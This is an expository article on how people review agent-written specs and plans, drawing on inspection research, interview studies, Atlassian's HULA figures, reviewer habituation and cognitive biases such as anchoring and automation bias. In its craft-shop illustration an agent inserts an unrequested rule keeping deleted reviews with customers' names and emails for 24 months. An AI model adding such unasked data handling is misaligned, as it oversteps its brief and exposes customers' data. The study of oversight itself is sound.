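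Review time depends on how closely the reviewer reads. The table assumes 240 words a minute for ordinary reading of non-fiction and 100 words a minute for careful study, including pauses to think and reread. Its third speed is the rate recommended for formal inspection, in which a trained team checks a document against a checklist and records every defect it finds. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, gives an optimal rate of about one 300-word page an hour.

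| Text | Words | Ordinary reading | Careful study | Formal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Spec Kit spec | 1,286 | 5 min | 13 min | 4 h 20 min |
| Kiro package (illustrative) | 2,600 | 11 min | 26 min | 8 h 40 min |
| Eberhardt's first package | about 14,500 | 1 h | 2 h 25 min | 48 h |

The Kiro figure comes from the earlier illustration, which assumes all three files are as long as a typical requirements file. The figure for Eberhardt's package excludes the constitution, which he needed only once, and assumes six words per line, counting blank lines. He spent just under three hours on the remaining files, which by this estimate is roughly the pace of careful study.

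About 15 minutes is a reasonable amount of time to spend reviewing a typical spec before an agent builds a feature. At least with Spec Kit, most of the review burden comes from the other documents that accompany the spec.

The times in the inspection column look absurdly long by comparison, and the recommended rate varies widely, from 0.2 to 1.8 pages an hour. Even at the fastest rate, the median spec would take nearly two and a half hours. A session described by Scrum Inc. gives an idea of what people do with an hour per page. Using the methods of Tom Gilb, a long-standing advocate of inspecting specifications, the participants found 33 defects in an hour. Gilb's data suggest that a first pass finds only about a third of the defects present. His paper proposes sampling defects rather than trying to remove them all, and a very slow rate is easier to justify for a sample page than for a whole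 package.

Inspections of ordinary project work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) provide a check on these figures. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 of them, in which teams averaging five people reviewed about 35 pages per inspection. The laboratory advised a limit of 40 pages for a two-hour meeting. On meeting time alone, that is 20 times Wagner's rate, but team members also prepared individually beforehand, and several people were working at once. Finding each defect took an average of 1.1 hours of staff time. By the paper's model, inspections found about 1.7 defects per page of requirements, so each page took nearly two staff hours. If a JPL page held about 450 words, the median Spec Kit spec would fill roughly three pages and take the team about five and a half staff hours in total, close to the table's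 figure for a single reader.

The two traditions clearly mean different things by "defect", since an article on the ACCU programmers' site puts the typical number of major defects at about 100 per 300-word page of requirements. By both accounts, a thorough search still takes hours per page, or close to it.

Inspecting code takes a long time too. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a rate of 125 statements an hour for individual preparation. If every line of Eberhardt's first increment were a statement, each inspector would need about five and a half hours to prepare. At this level of care, the spec alone would take less time to check than the code, but the whole package would take far more. This fits both the tool makers' claim about concise specs and the users' complaints about long ones.

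JPL could justify the effort because defects took longer to fix later. Kelly and colleagues report an average of half an hour per defect during inspection, against 5 to 17 hours during formal testing. Coding agents have probably narrowed that gap for simple bugs, such as the one Eberhardt fixed by pasting an error message. A wrong decision that has already shaped the database could still take a lot of work to reverse, so the argument for slow reading remains strongest for such decisions.

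### Why faster reading finds fewer defects

Reading a sentence takes less time than checking it. The craft shop's rule that only buyers can post reviews takes two or three seconds to read. To check it, the reader has to ask whether the shop wants this rule, remember what the data model allows, and notice that nothing covers a buyer who has returned the item. Someone reading at full speed can still spot an odd sentence, but has little time to compare it with another file or think of what is missing. NASA (2013) makes much the same point in its inspection standard, which warns that too many pages in too little time prevent inspectors from thoroughly understanding the technical details.

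Several studies of code inspection have found that inspectors catch fewer errors when they work faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* reports one measurement in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when working at 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% at 750 lines an hour. In another, the share fell from 1.6% to 0.6% as the rate rose from 50 to 200 lines an hour.

Multiplying each share by the speed gives about 5.6 errors found per hour at the slow rate in the first measurement and 6 at the fast one. In 1,500 lines, the slow inspection would find about 55 errors in ten hours, and the fast one 12 in two hours. By these figures, fast readers find about as many errors per hour as slow ones, but they stop after finding a small part of the total. A developer who spends five minutes on a long spec package may therefore catch something useful and still miss most of its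 problems.

NASA's records also give some evidence that slower inspections find more defects. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) drew on 2,529 inspections of requirements, designs, code and other material. Inspections that kept to the recommended page rate found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. The slower inspections also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour of effort. The difference in average defects came entirely from inspections before 1995. The later averages, 4.4 and 4.1, were not significantly different, but only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended rate. NASA's 2013 standard cites a further analysis that did find the effect on contemporary projects.

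None of this proves that speed alone causes the misses, because inspectors may slow down when they keep finding errors and hurry through material that is in good shape. Proofreading research is less open to this objection, since experimenters know where the errors are and can count the ones readers miss. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that this research also found that faster readers caught a substantially smaller percentage of spelling errors. Errors in a spec are usually harder to see than misspellings, so haste could reduce detection even more there.

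The person at an approval gate often reviews alone, which may add to the problem. At JPL, Kelly and colleagues found that team inspections of code caught about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer. The lone reviewers probably had more defects to find, because all the code they audited was new and most of the code the teams inspected was reused.

Reading quickly does less harm when reviewers know which parts need closer attention. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors covered about 630 lines of code an hour, several times the recommended rate, and still found what the researchers considered a reasonable number of defects. Counting blank lines and comments inflated the rate, but each inspector also had a checklist that pointed to particular parts of the code, and read the rest faster.

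## Do people read what they approve?

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents write. Six skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or accepted them with little review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page before accepting a plan.

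Five of the ten had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Four of those five also belonged to the group of six, so seven interviewees described at least one of these habits. Felder and colleagues distinguish three forms of selective review:

- Limited reading, where the developer looks at only part of the plan or stops after a set time.
- Acceptance despite incomplete understanding, where the developer may have read the whole plan but couldn't follow all of it.
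- Routine confirmation, where the developer approves out of habit. One interviewee had become so used to an agent's repeated requests that the response was just "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", with no discussion.

The clearest case of rubber-stamping is approving plans out of habit, without reading them. A reviewer who reads only one page can still reject the plan if that page contains a mistake. A shorter plan would probably help that reviewer, but it wouldn't help one who has stopped reading.

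Reading a plan in full might not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request, rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. A developer who didn't know about the constraint could have read the whole plan and still approved it.

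The ten interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and nine worked at large software companies. Most used a single Markdown plan rather than a full spec package. The interviews are good evidence that some professionals have these habits, but ten people are too few to show how common the habits are.

### Why developers approve plans they haven't fully read

The interviewees said they accepted plans they didn't fully understand mainly because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result.

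Reversibility is a reasonable argument for skipping sections about a small code change, but a mistake can waste time even if it does no permanent damage. One interviewee said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If that section would have taken two minutes to read, skipping sections like it would still save time overall as long as fewer than one in 15 caused a delay that long. Skipping is much harder to justify for a decision about stored customer data, where a mistake could take days to undo.

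Inspecting the result works if developers do it. The interviewee who read the code line by line did, but another barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Each of them still checks either the plan or the code reasonably thoroughly. But a developer could skim the plan because the code comes later, then skim the code because the plan was approved, and never check either thoroughly.

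*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that five of its 17 interviewees relied on the plan when they reviewed the output, which gives some reason to worry about whether people read what they approve. At least some of the five had worked on the plan beforehand. One questioned the agent about its choices, with questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?", and another had the agent research the problem and then asked it further questions. Relying on a plan is more defensible after that kind of scrutiny, although the agent may still depart from the plan.

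Developers also review more carefully when the stakes are higher. One of the 17 was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo whose design didn't matter. Another approved every line of code in larger systems, because colleagues making integration decisions relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

### Who reads the whole spec?

Agarwal and colleagues found similar habits among people who use specs. They classified 19 of their 21 interviewees by how they reviewed them:

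| Group | Read in full | Read partially | Left the review mainly to agents | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool users (13) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool makers (8) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ten of the 13 tool users therefore didn't usually read the whole spec themselves. Those who left the review to agents had other models criticize the draft, or had a model look for gaps or check whether earlier concerns had been addressed. One of them found long agent-written specs hard to read and thought human attention was the bottleneck.

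All three tool users who read specs in full worked in organisations that had adopted spec-driven development as a process. In one, several people divided the review by section, and in another, a tech lead had to approve the spec. A reader who expects questions from colleagues has an extra reason to read carefully. But these organisations may also do riskier work or employ more cautious people. A fourth tool user, whose organisation had also adopted the process, still left most of the review to agents.

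A thorough reading matters most when the spec is the last thing a person checks closely. Of the ten interviewees who let agents build from an approved spec with little supervision, three read it in full, three read it partially, three left the review mainly to agents and one was not classified. Of the seven who approved each phase of a change separately, three read in full, three read partially and one left the review mainly to agents. Both groups are tiny, but they show no sign that people read more thoroughly when more depends on the spec.

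The categories are also fairly rough, because a person can read a spec to decide what they want and still leave another agent to check it for errors. One interviewee in the delegating group described "forcing them to write a spec which I read" as part of a productive conversation with the agent about what to build.

### What public repositories record

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Public repositories provide a record of behaviour, though a thin one. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that more than one person had worked on a spec in their 266 repositories. They counted the people who had committed each file, and the comments that reviewers had attached to particular lines of a spec in pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can discuss before it joins the main code.)

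They found few such signs:

- 98.3% of the spec files had a single author.
- In 63% of the repositories, only one person had ever changed a spec.
- The specs had 1,731 line comments in total, and bots wrote 68.5% of them.
- People wrote the other 545 comments, but 79% of those were replies in threads that someone else had started.
- People started only 112 threads, in 31 repositories. That is about one for every 330 specs.

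This is good evidence that colleagues rarely discuss specs on GitHub, at least in these projects, but very weak evidence about whether the person who approved a spec read it. When a developer commits a spec written by an agent, the repository records one author and no comments, whether the developer spent an hour reading it or didn't read it at all. It also doesn't record corrections made in the chat before the first commit, or any discussion the team may have had in a meeting.

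Many specs also never pass through a pull request. In a wider search of 949 repositories, the researchers found only 581 with pull requests that changed a spec. Of those pull requests, 81% also changed code. Comments on a spec changed alongside code may come too late to serve as approval before the agent writes the code.

Revision history is also ambiguous. About 74% of the files from both Kiro and Spec Kit have just one recorded commit. This could mean that developers accepted the drafts without correction, corrected them before committing, or combined several edits into one commit.

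### What an 82% approval rate meant at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian has published figures on approvals. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that Atlassian built into its task tracker, Jira. HULA read a task, listed the code files to change and drafted a plan for each. An engineer could edit the list and the plan, or add instructions and ask for a new plan. HULA wrote the code only after the engineer approved the plan.

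Atlassian began rolling out the system to its own staff in July 2024 and had made it available to 2,600 of them by mid-September. The researchers followed 663 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
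| Team merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. Many engineers may have approved plans they should have rejected.

There are other explanations, though. The code could be wrong even when the plan was right, and users often complained of incorrect or incomplete code. Engineers could also repair a plan before approving it, so the 82% may include plans that were poor at first. And because engineers could abandon the code after looking at it, they may often have approved a plan out of curiosity rather than considered judgement. The approval rate alone can't separate the two.

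The study also shows how a plan can look better than it is. In the survey, 71% of users agreed that the files HULA picked were relevant. But when the researchers ran HULA without human help on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, it found on average only 30% of the files that engineers had actually changed. These results can both be true, because a reader can easily judge whether each listed file is relevant but has to know the code base to notice which ones are missing.

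HULA ran on GPT-4, so the quality of its plans is weak evidence of how well current agents plan. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development life cycle) describes a workflow in which people still approve plans that agents draft. Agents then review the code against the team's standards and the original plan before a human reviewer sees it. If a person approves a mistaken plan, the agents check the code against that mistaken plan.

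### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

The interviewee who learned to press Enter described a habit that grew with repetition. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change in code reviews. They used public records of pull requests that coding agents wrote between January and July 2025, and followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

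The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. The rates look low because many reviews contain only comments, with no approval or request for changes. The researchers also divided each person's reviews into ten equal steps and pooled the results. Between the first step and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

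In the same repositories, approvals of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Nor were they just seeing easier changes from the agents, because the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded, since the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews, which the researchers call reflexive habituation. The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would have approved more often but kept inspecting as closely.

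Comments reflect the problems reviewers raise as well as the effort they put in, which weakens this argument. If an agent's code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will approve more often and find less to comment on. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from the effect of time, and found that experience mattered more. But experience grows with time, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. The study shows that approval rose and commenting fell. Habituation is a plausible cause, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as an explanation.

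It's also unclear whether the result applies to specs. A code reviewer can run the tests, while the reader of a spec has little besides the text to judge it by. That could make habituation worse. But a developer reviewing a spec for their own feature may care more about it than a maintainer who receives an agent's pull request.

### A test for rubber-stamping

An approval rate depends on the quality of the documents as well as the care of the reviewer. To separate the two, one needs to know how often the reviewer approves a defective document compared with a sound one. Let *a* be the chance of approving a sound spec, *b* the chance of approving a defective one and *q* the share of specs that are defective. Then:

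approval rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

A careful reviewer has a high *a* and a low *b*. A rubber-stamper's *a* and *b* are about equal, because the decision doesn't depend on the spec's content. The table shows an example for 200 specs, using invented numbers.

| Case | Sound specs approved | Defective specs approved | Approval rate | Defective share of approved specs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
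| Careful reviewer | 152 of 160 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 82% | 7% |
| Rubber-stamper | 131 of 160 (82%) | 33 of 40 (83%) | 82% | 20% |
| Careful reviewer, better agent | 171 of 180 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 88.5% | 3% |
| Reviewer grows careless, same agent | 152 of 160 (95%) | 25 of 40 (63%) | 88.5% | 14% |

The careful reviewer and the rubber-stamper both approve 82% of specs, the same rate as the engineers at Atlassian. The careful reviewer cuts the share of defective specs from 20% to 7%, while the rubber-stamper leaves it at 20% without improving on having no review at all. The rubber-stamper's rejections might simply be the specs that arrive on a busy afternoon. A rubber-stamper who approved everything would have a 100% approval rate, but so would a careful reviewer whose agent made no mistakes.

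In the last two rows, the approval rate rises from 82% to 88.5%, in one case because the agent is better and in the other because the reviewer is less careful. Yu and colleagues found an increase of about the same size between the earlier and later halves of people's reviews, but their data can't show which kind of change produced it.

Even approving a plan without comment can be the right decision. In the timed experiment by Felder and colleagues, developers accepted a plan without any question or request in seven of the 32 sessions. Agents later built code from all 32 plans, and all of it passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour.

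An organisation could estimate *b* by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many get through review. It should count an error as caught if the reviewer corrects it and then approves the spec, since correction is half the purpose of the review. Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. If 20% of specs are defective, a developer who reviews one every working day needs most of a year to see 40 defective ones, and some of the defects may never be found.

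Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate changes alongside defects found later, which would be a step towards this test. They also suggest a second inspection after a long run of approvals, but such a run is only weak evidence of careless review. If each decision is independent, the careful reviewer with an 82% approval rate has about a 14% chance of approving any given ten specs in a row.

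### When partial reading makes sense

Reading only part of a spec can be reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues argue that spec-driven development is partly meant to work this way, because some parts of a spec matter more to the approver than others. A developer with 15 minutes may do better to study ten acceptance criteria than to read every file path at the same speed.

Their interviews offer some support for this. Eleven of the 21 practitioners set or checked acceptance criteria themselves, defined tests, or reviewed tests that agents wrote. Only two of the eleven described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. People who don't mention a problem may still have it, and the researchers say they can't show that these practices prevented defects. But the difference does suggest that a person's attention is well spent on the conditions the software has to meet.

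The test for rubber-stamping can account for selective reading if it measures approval rates separately for each type of defect. Suppose a reader approves 10% of the specs with a wrong acceptance criterion and 90% of those with an outdated library version. If the agent's automated tests reliably catch outdated libraries, the reader has probably chosen well what to check, but a single combined approval rate would make them look careless.

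Not everyone who reads specs partially seems to make this choice. Of the 12 interviewees who read specs partially or mainly delegated the review, only four also set or checked the criteria or tests. Some of the other eight may have reviewed the finished code instead. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that when agents take over the whole spec review, no person decides what the software should do.

A selective reader also has to know where the important decisions are. In the craft shop's spec, the acceptance criteria might not cover who can post a review, but the data model might require every review to have an order number. That rule would exclude anyone who received the craft as a gift. A shop owner who reads the criteria and skips the data model would approve the rule without seeing it.

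## Does a finished draft change what a reviewer notices?

Suppose the owner of the craft shop reads every line of the next draft. Among the acceptance criteria is one that nobody asked for:

> WHEN a shopper deletes a review THE SYSTEM SHALL retain it for 24 months.

The data model has a matching field for the deletion date, and it stores each shopper's full name and email address with the review. The owner changes "retain it" to "keep a hidden copy", because the original wording could mean that the review stays visible on the site. Two years seems rather long, so the owner makes it 12 months. The owner also has the agent rename a confusing field in the data model, and then approves the package.

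All three corrections improve the spec. But the shop will now keep reviews that its customers have deleted, along with their names and email addresses, because the agent chose to keep them and the owner edited only the details.

This isn't rubber-stamping, since the owner read carefully and changed things. Four different effects could explain it, and people who complain about agent-written specs can easily run them together:

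| Effect | How it works | What the owner does | What would probably change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Judgement starts from the proposal and doesn't move far enough | Cuts 24 months to 12, but not to zero | A draft that proposed 30 days |
| Over-reliance on automation | The system's output replaces the reader's own checking | Assumes the agent found a legal reason to keep reviews | Learning that a new intern wrote the rule |
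| Fixation | A given solution crowds out others | Renames a field instead of asking for a simpler data model | Sketching a solution before seeing the draft |
| Confidence from length or polish | The amount or finish of the text passes for quality | Feels that someone must have thought retention through | The same rule as a rough one-line note |

As the last column shows, cutting the spec to one page might reduce the effect of length, but a one-page spec can still contain "24 months" and anchor the owner to that figure.

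### Anchoring on a first proposal

In the usual account of anchoring, people start from a proposed value, adjust it and stop too soon. A first proposal can also narrow a search, because people examine what it includes and neglect the rest.

Software research has better evidence for the narrowed search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers started a third of the reviews with no existing review, a third with a ChatGPT review they could edit, cut or extend, and a third with a review that covered every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as automatically generated.

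Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept an average of 7.1 of its 8.8 issues. They also tended to comment on the same lines as ChatGPT, so their reviews overlapped more. Together, their 24 reviews covered 371 different lines, while the 24 unaided reviews covered 484.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, yet the developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as the developers who started from nothing. If the developers with ChatGPT's reviews had searched as well as the unaided developers, and independently of ChatGPT, they would have ended up with about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). A realistic figure is probably lower, since ChatGPT and people are likely to find many of the same easy problems, but developers still seem to have searched less on their own when they started from a review. They didn't save a significant amount of time, and they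 were no more confident in their reviews. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has submitted their own comments, a simple form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing.

These findings apply only partly to specs. The developers reviewed a program alongside a separate list of comments, whereas a spec is both the thing to review and the first proposal. Its headings could still direct a reviewer's attention as ChatGPT's comments did. If the craft shop's spec has a section on retention and none on abusive reviews, the owner will probably think about retention but not abusive reviews. A colleague who reads the same spec will start from the same headings, so a second reader may add less than hoped.

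The experiment also didn't test whether a particular value in a draft influences the value people choose. People may well cut 24 months to 12 when they would otherwise have chosen zero, but that is an inference from anchoring in other settings, and nobody seems to have measured it in specs.

### Over-reliance on what a machine produced

Over-reliance, or automation bias, depends more on a proposal's source than on its content. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes aviation research in which automated cues seemed to make people less likely to look for other information or to think through what they had. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, the bias is more likely when the workload is high, the task is complex, time is short, or people trust the system giving the advice. Reviewing a long spec package before a deadline could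 easily involve all four conditions.

The closest experiment on plans is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people recruited online worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. The agent, which used GPT-3.5, drafted a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Only some participants could edit the plans, but all of them said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

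The two groups that couldn't edit are the easiest to interpret because everyone in them judged the same text. The table gives the range between those groups and the agent's success rate without human help.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
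| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted a flawed plan, the same share as trusted a sound one. If trust counts as approval, they were rubber-stamping by the earlier test, because their judgement did not separate good plans from bad.

Some of the trust was reasonable, though. The flawed repayment plan usually worked anyway. The Japan trip plan was correct, and the agent failed because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

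The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges every time. The researchers had explained this rule in a tutorial, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it. The notes that misled the agent in Böckeler's trial also looked fine, and the problem again lay in how the agent would act on them.

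Letting people edit the plans had limited benefits. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The currency task then succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, but people also damaged all three of the sound plans. Success on the alarm task was 75–82% in the groups that could edit, compared with 89–95% in the groups that couldn't. Edits are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has found what is wrong. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded.

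These were strangers doing small tasks for modest pay, with a model now several generations old. A developer who has to maintain the result has more reason to be suspicious, but professional stakes and training don't remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

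A radiologist can check the suggestion against the image, but nothing in the package shows the craft shop's owner whether 24 months is a legal requirement. On the other hand, the radiologists had to pick a category for every image, while a reader of a spec can stop and ask the agent for its reason. *Augmentation or erosion* also says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes people rely on AI more, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

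In one experiment that did use requirements documents, *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 students to inspect two sets of about 40 requirements for simple video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. About half the requirements in each set had a known weakness, such as a vague pronoun or a contradiction with another requirement. The students identified weaknesses less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and took about as long. Students who used ChatGPT in the first session also improved less in the second.

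This shows that AI help can make novices worse at inspecting requirements, but people had written the documents, and ChatGPT only helped inspect them. The study used nine types of weakness, including subjective language, inconsistent numbers and ambiguities. A student looking for these might have objected to "retain it", as the owner of the craft shop did. But the owner's reworded rule has none of the nine, so a student who caught every weakness on the list would still have let it through. The list doesn't cover a clear and consistent requirement that nobody wanted.

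There is also some evidence against over-reliance. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, labelled parts of human-written Python code as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny and more time, so believing that a machine wrote something doesn't automatically make developers careless. However, the files averaged only 77 lines, and the reviewers knew they were there to review code.

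### Fixation on the solution in the draft

Fixation is a narrowing of the alternatives people consider. In design research, people who see an example solution tend to produce something very similar. Unlike anchoring, fixation doesn't require a value to adjust. For example, the owner who renames a field has already accepted that reviews need this kind of data model.

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, tested whether the wording of a list alone can produce a similar narrowing. They gave people a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design it on paper. One version called the features "ideas" and used sentences like "The system might measure calorie intake". The other called them "requirements" and changed "might" to "shall". In a second experiment, the requirements were also listed in order of priority. The participants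 were 42 postgraduates in Britain and 34 in Finland. Expert judges scored the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing which list each participant had received.

| Average score | Ideas | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, first experiment | 3.43 | 2.67 |
| Originality, second experiment | 3.06 | 2.06 |
| Practicality, first experiment | 2.52 | 3.48 |
| Practicality, second experiment | 1.94 | 3.12 |

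Changing one verb and one label lowered the designs' originality by most of a point or more and raised their practicality by about a point. People whose list was labelled "requirements" also rated it as more important to their designs. Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word makes a problem seem largely solved, and they call the result requirements fixation. One symptom would be failing to question doubtful or conflicting items.

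The effect of the wording is better supported than that explanation for it. If fixation lowered originality, people who gave the list more weight should have produced less original designs. There was a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

The study's wording carries over directly to Kiro, which writes its acceptance criteria with "THE SYSTEM SHALL". An agent's guess about retention therefore has the same grammar as a requirement the owner insisted on. The study's task carries over less well, because participants designed something new instead of reviewing a draft. About two-thirds of the British group also had no software engineering background, and Mohanani and colleagues say earlier research suggests that expert designers are more sceptical of given constraints, however they are presented.

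It also isn't clear that the craft shop should mind. A review form doesn't need to be original, and a practical design may be what the owner wants. Earlier experiments summarised by Mohanani and colleagues found that common examples cause more fixation than unusual ones, but also that good examples lead to better designs than flawed examples or none. An agent's data model is likely to be conventional. It might narrow the owner's thinking and still be better than anything the owner would have come up with. Fixation does more harm when the shop hasn't decided what kind of product it wants.

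### Confidence from length and polish

The fourth possible effect is that a long, well-organised document suggests to reviewers that somebody put a lot of work into it. That was a fair inference for most of the history of software, but it no longer holds when an agent drafts the document.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length on a much smaller scale. In one experiment, 179 people saw a question, an AI model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the medium ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words.

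People were more confident after a short explanation than after none, and more confident still after a long one. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, so the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't.

The longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

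Even the long explanations were less than a tenth as long as a typical Spec Kit spec. Nobody knows whether confidence keeps rising across 1,300 words, or whether readers get tired and suspicious, as Böckeler did. Most participants knew little about the subjects of the questions. Their own answers were about as accurate as the model's, so they had little to judge by except the text. An experienced developer reading a design for a familiar system is in a better position, but a product manager reading a database schema may not be.

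In experiments on plans, by contrast, people tended to prefer those with fewer steps and fewer words. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two AI-written plans. People first picked the plan they thought would help them more, and were then randomly assigned one of the two to follow.

They also weren't good at choosing the more helpful plan. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Individuals did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen. One trivia question asked for the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. People liked a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit", which led five of them to an irrelevant page about a single film. The plainer plan, to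 look for his "major films", worked every time.

Some flaws were practically impossible to see in advance. One popular plan failed because a web search returned the wrong article, which only became clear when somebody tried it. A reader of a spec has the same difficulty when a library doesn't behave as documented.

The most likely reason people trust longer explanations but prefer shorter plans is that Balepur and colleagues' participants expected to carry out the plan themselves, so extra steps meant extra work. Participants in the other experiment only had to judge an answer. The person who approves a spec is somewhere in between, because the agent does the building but the person has to read the spec. A long spec might therefore reassure a reviewer who glances at it but annoy one who tries to read it properly.

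There is less evidence on the effect of polished writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison of ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors. Health professionals rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but not as significantly more accurate. In that small sample, they did not seem to mistake good writing for medical accuracy.

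How certain the text sounds probably matters more than how polished it is. Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence in the answers fell sharply with each step down, whatever the length. When the researchers kept only cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A criterion that uses "SHALL" sounds fully certain, whether the agent had good reason to include it or made it up.

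### Why a missing decision is harder to see than a wrong one

A reader who checks each line of a spec will eventually reach any error in it. To find an omission, the reader has to think of the question independently and then notice that the spec doesn't answer it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* makes the same distinction for automation bias, where errors of commission come from following bad advice and errors of omission come from failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

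The craft shop's spec includes the 24 months, so the owner has a chance to object. But if the spec also omits what happens when a shopper posts a seller's home address in a review, no sentence looks wrong. The neat section on retention may make the omission harder to notice, because a spec that covers something as minor as deleted reviews seems likely to cover everything important. Atlassian's engineers had a similar problem with HULA, whose file lists mostly looked relevant but omitted many necessary files.

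The best measurement of the difference comes from AI reviewers. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 public software design documents. Every document came with an invented conversation in which a developer and an agent had agreed on the design. An AI model then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

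| Planted defect | Example | Found from the document alone | Found with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | Tests should not write to disk | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| An agreed value is wrong | Chat commands expire after five minutes, not 60 seconds | 0.2% | 98.3% |
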